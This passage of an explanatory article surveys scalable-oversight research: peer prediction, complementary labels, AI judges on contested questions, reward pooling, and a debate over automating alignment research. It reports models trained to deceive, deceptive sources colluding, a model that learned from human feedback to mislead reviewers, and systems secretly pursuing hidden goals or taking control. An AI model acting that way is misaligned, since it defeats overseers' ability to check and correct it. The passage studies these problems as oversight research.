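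In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an AI model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction with an expert about sixty times smaller than the model. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert could answer few of the questions alone. The researchers used the known answers to the questions only to measure the result.

The method works much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the method works worst in the subjects where a developer without an answer key most needs it.

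Deceptive answers can also score higher than honest ones when enough sources are deceptive. With four sources and one mid-sized expert, this happened once at least two sources were deceptive. A much smaller expert was more resistant, but the researchers consider collusion an open problem.

### Labels that only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) deals with questions too broad for any one specialist. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. Researchers call this verdict a complementary label, because it marks an answer as wrong.

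Suppose a question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The developer picks one answer at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the developer records whether the AI system had avoided that answer. Over many questions, she calculates q, the share of rejected answers that the system avoided. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

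A system can choose the rejected answer only when it is wrong. There are K − 1 wrong answers, so each wrong choice has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the rejected one. With four possible answers, a system that is wrong 30% of the time will therefore choose the rejected answer 10% of the time. That makes q 90%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

Rejections carry less information than correct answers, so a developer needs more of them. In this example, she would need about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time, she would need about 7,100.

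On a set of medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, rejections gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%, and the estimate from rejections was too imprecise to be much use. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from existing answer keys, so these experiments test the arithmetic but don't show how often real cardiologists wrongly rule out heart disease.

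The method works without an answer key, but only when there is exactly one right answer. Suppose an AI system writes four endings for each story and picks one at random, and every editor finds the same two acceptable. The system picks an acceptable ending half the time. Each editor rejects one of the two bad endings, so the system picks the rejected ending a quarter of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.75 − 2, or 25%. That is half the true figure, even though the editors agree on which endings are acceptable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that when the truth itself is ambiguous, neither kind of label has a reliable definition.

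Asking specialists only what they can rule out still helps find faults. A surgeon, a lawyer and a historian can each reject a story's errors in their own field without having to judge whether the story is good.

### AI judges on questions that divide people

Developers sometimes give an AI judge questions they can't settle themselves. Radharapu and colleagues studied this practice using about 900 questions that have two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, whether parallel universes exist, and whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. For several of the datasets they drew on, they knew how people had answered and chose questions on which no more than 70% had agreed.

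The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Each model answered the questions itself, with an option such as "debatable". It also judged short arguments for the two sides, either by comparing them or by scoring each out of ten. It then judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. The researchers counted "debatable", ties and equal scores as neutral.

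The models were generally most neutral when they answered for themselves. Comparing two arguments made every model less neutral overall. Scoring the arguments separately produced more ties on some kinds of question. Debate usually reduced neutrality, although it made the Llama models more neutral in a few areas. Changing the debaters barely affected the results, so neutrality depended mostly on which model was judging. On questions with known human answers, the more decisive judges were worse at matching how people's answers were split.

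A model acting as a judge can prefer one of two arguments because it is better written, so a preference does not establish that the model has a hidden opinion. Radharapu and colleagues found some evidence of this. When both sides were well expressed, judges that scored them separately often gave them equal marks, apparently because the marks depended more on reasoning and presentation than on the position taken. When the researchers replaced the arguments with single words such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both sides very low marks and was extremely neutral between them.

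Either explanation is a concern if the verdicts will be used to train another model, because that model would learn the judge's opinion or the kind of presentation the judge favors. A developer can at least let judges declare a tie. In early tests without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side even when answering for itself.

The researchers point out that neutrality isn't always the right aim. Countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but a chatbot used in one country may need to state that country's law. Presenting two sides as tied is also inaccurate when people divide 70 to 30.

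### What training does with unresolved disagreement

When a developer trains a model on conflicting verdicts, the disagreement can disappear from the reward without anyone having resolved it. Suppose half of the editors add two points to a story for an open ending, the other half subtract two points for it, and all of them add half a point for smooth sentences. On average, an open ending adds nothing and smooth sentences add half a point. A model trained on the average will learn to write smoothly and learn nothing about endings, although every editor cares four times as much about the ending.

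A model that learns to write smooth sentences has improved. This becomes a problem when polish raises the model's scores more than anything else does, and the model keeps adding it long after the editors would have preferred a better plot. Pooled scores may keep rising throughout. The developer could notice the problem by looking at individual editors' scores, or by asking the editors whether they would choose to read another story by the same model.

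Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model's stories contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes the share of each kind that reviewers catch, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones will be left.

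| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the stories | 100 | 26 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 74 | 9 |
| Share of errors that reviewers find | 74% | 35% |

The stories have about a quarter as many errors as before, but reviewers find only about an eighth as many, so the improvement looks twice as large as it is. Something similar can happen with real models. In one test, Qiu and colleagues used a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, without anyone telling it to deceive.

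### When experts disagree about AI safety research

The same difficulty affects alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers hope AI systems will do much of this research, and somebody will have to judge the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts the work by how people can check it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Some resembles physics or biology, where experiments and mathematics expose bad ideas. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

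Conceptual research includes identifying new dangers, planning an overall strategy, and judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. It also includes forecasting the distant future, because although events will eventually settle a forecast, the answer isn't available when someone has to judge it. Difficulty doesn't make an idea conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

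A developer might aim for an AI that does research as well as the best human experts. But experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so Carlsmith asks whose idea of top-level work the developer should use. He adds that philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as a good argument or a strong objection, even when they reject each other's conclusions. Editors may be in a similar position if they agree that a story is competent but disagree about whether to publish it.

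He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find them, or have AI systems forecast events that happened after their training data ends. This approach is promising because it produces evidence with few resources. But these tests again use questions with known answers, and success on them may not carry over to questions on which experts disagree.

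A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong objects that ordinary science depends more on conceptual progress than Carlsmith allows. If that is right, experiments will be harder to judge than he hopes. The value of an experiment on honesty, for instance, depends on whether the researchers have a good idea of what honesty in a model would look like. But companies that want AI systems to do biology would then have a commercial reason to make them good at conceptual work too.

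Another suggestion is to learn from how science converges on truths nobody knew beforehand. Experiments show which ideas work, reviewers criticise each other's papers, and people who care about a problem share even their partial results. Markets reward people who back a good idea before its success is obvious. Each of these has a rough counterpart in AI training. For example, a developer could train one model to make forecasts and reward another for arguments that improve them.

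Reviewing is the least promising of these for an overseer, because authors can learn to please reviewers much as a model learns to please a reward model. Markets look better, but they require bets that someone can eventually settle. Nobody can settle a bet on whether a story deserves a 5 or an 8, unless the bet is on what score some group of readers will give it. Bets about whether an AI system is safe can be settled, but perhaps only after the system has done harm.

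In their main reply, Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects its mistakes but think the corrections would come too late. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment undermined the idea in 1887, and Einstein's theory of relativity followed in 1905. That 18-year delay was tolerable in physics, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

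More research doesn't necessarily reduce this risk. Suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result about a new AI system. Each result is certain to appear if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of appearing if it is secretly pursuing its own goals. If these two possibilities start out equally likely, ten independent results reduce the chance of hidden goals to about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and the results would have appeared whether or not the system is safe, the chance of hidden goals is about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the systems that produce it share training data and methods.

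Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting evidence in time. He points out that people often make sound predictions about situations they have never tested. For example, he says that before handing an acquaintance a knife, he can be confident that the acquaintance won't stab him. He also expects that researchers could study even very powerful systems before those systems had a real opportunity to take control. Bowkis and colleagues answer that developers can currently test their safety methods reliably only on systems weaker than people, and that those methods may stop working on stronger ones.
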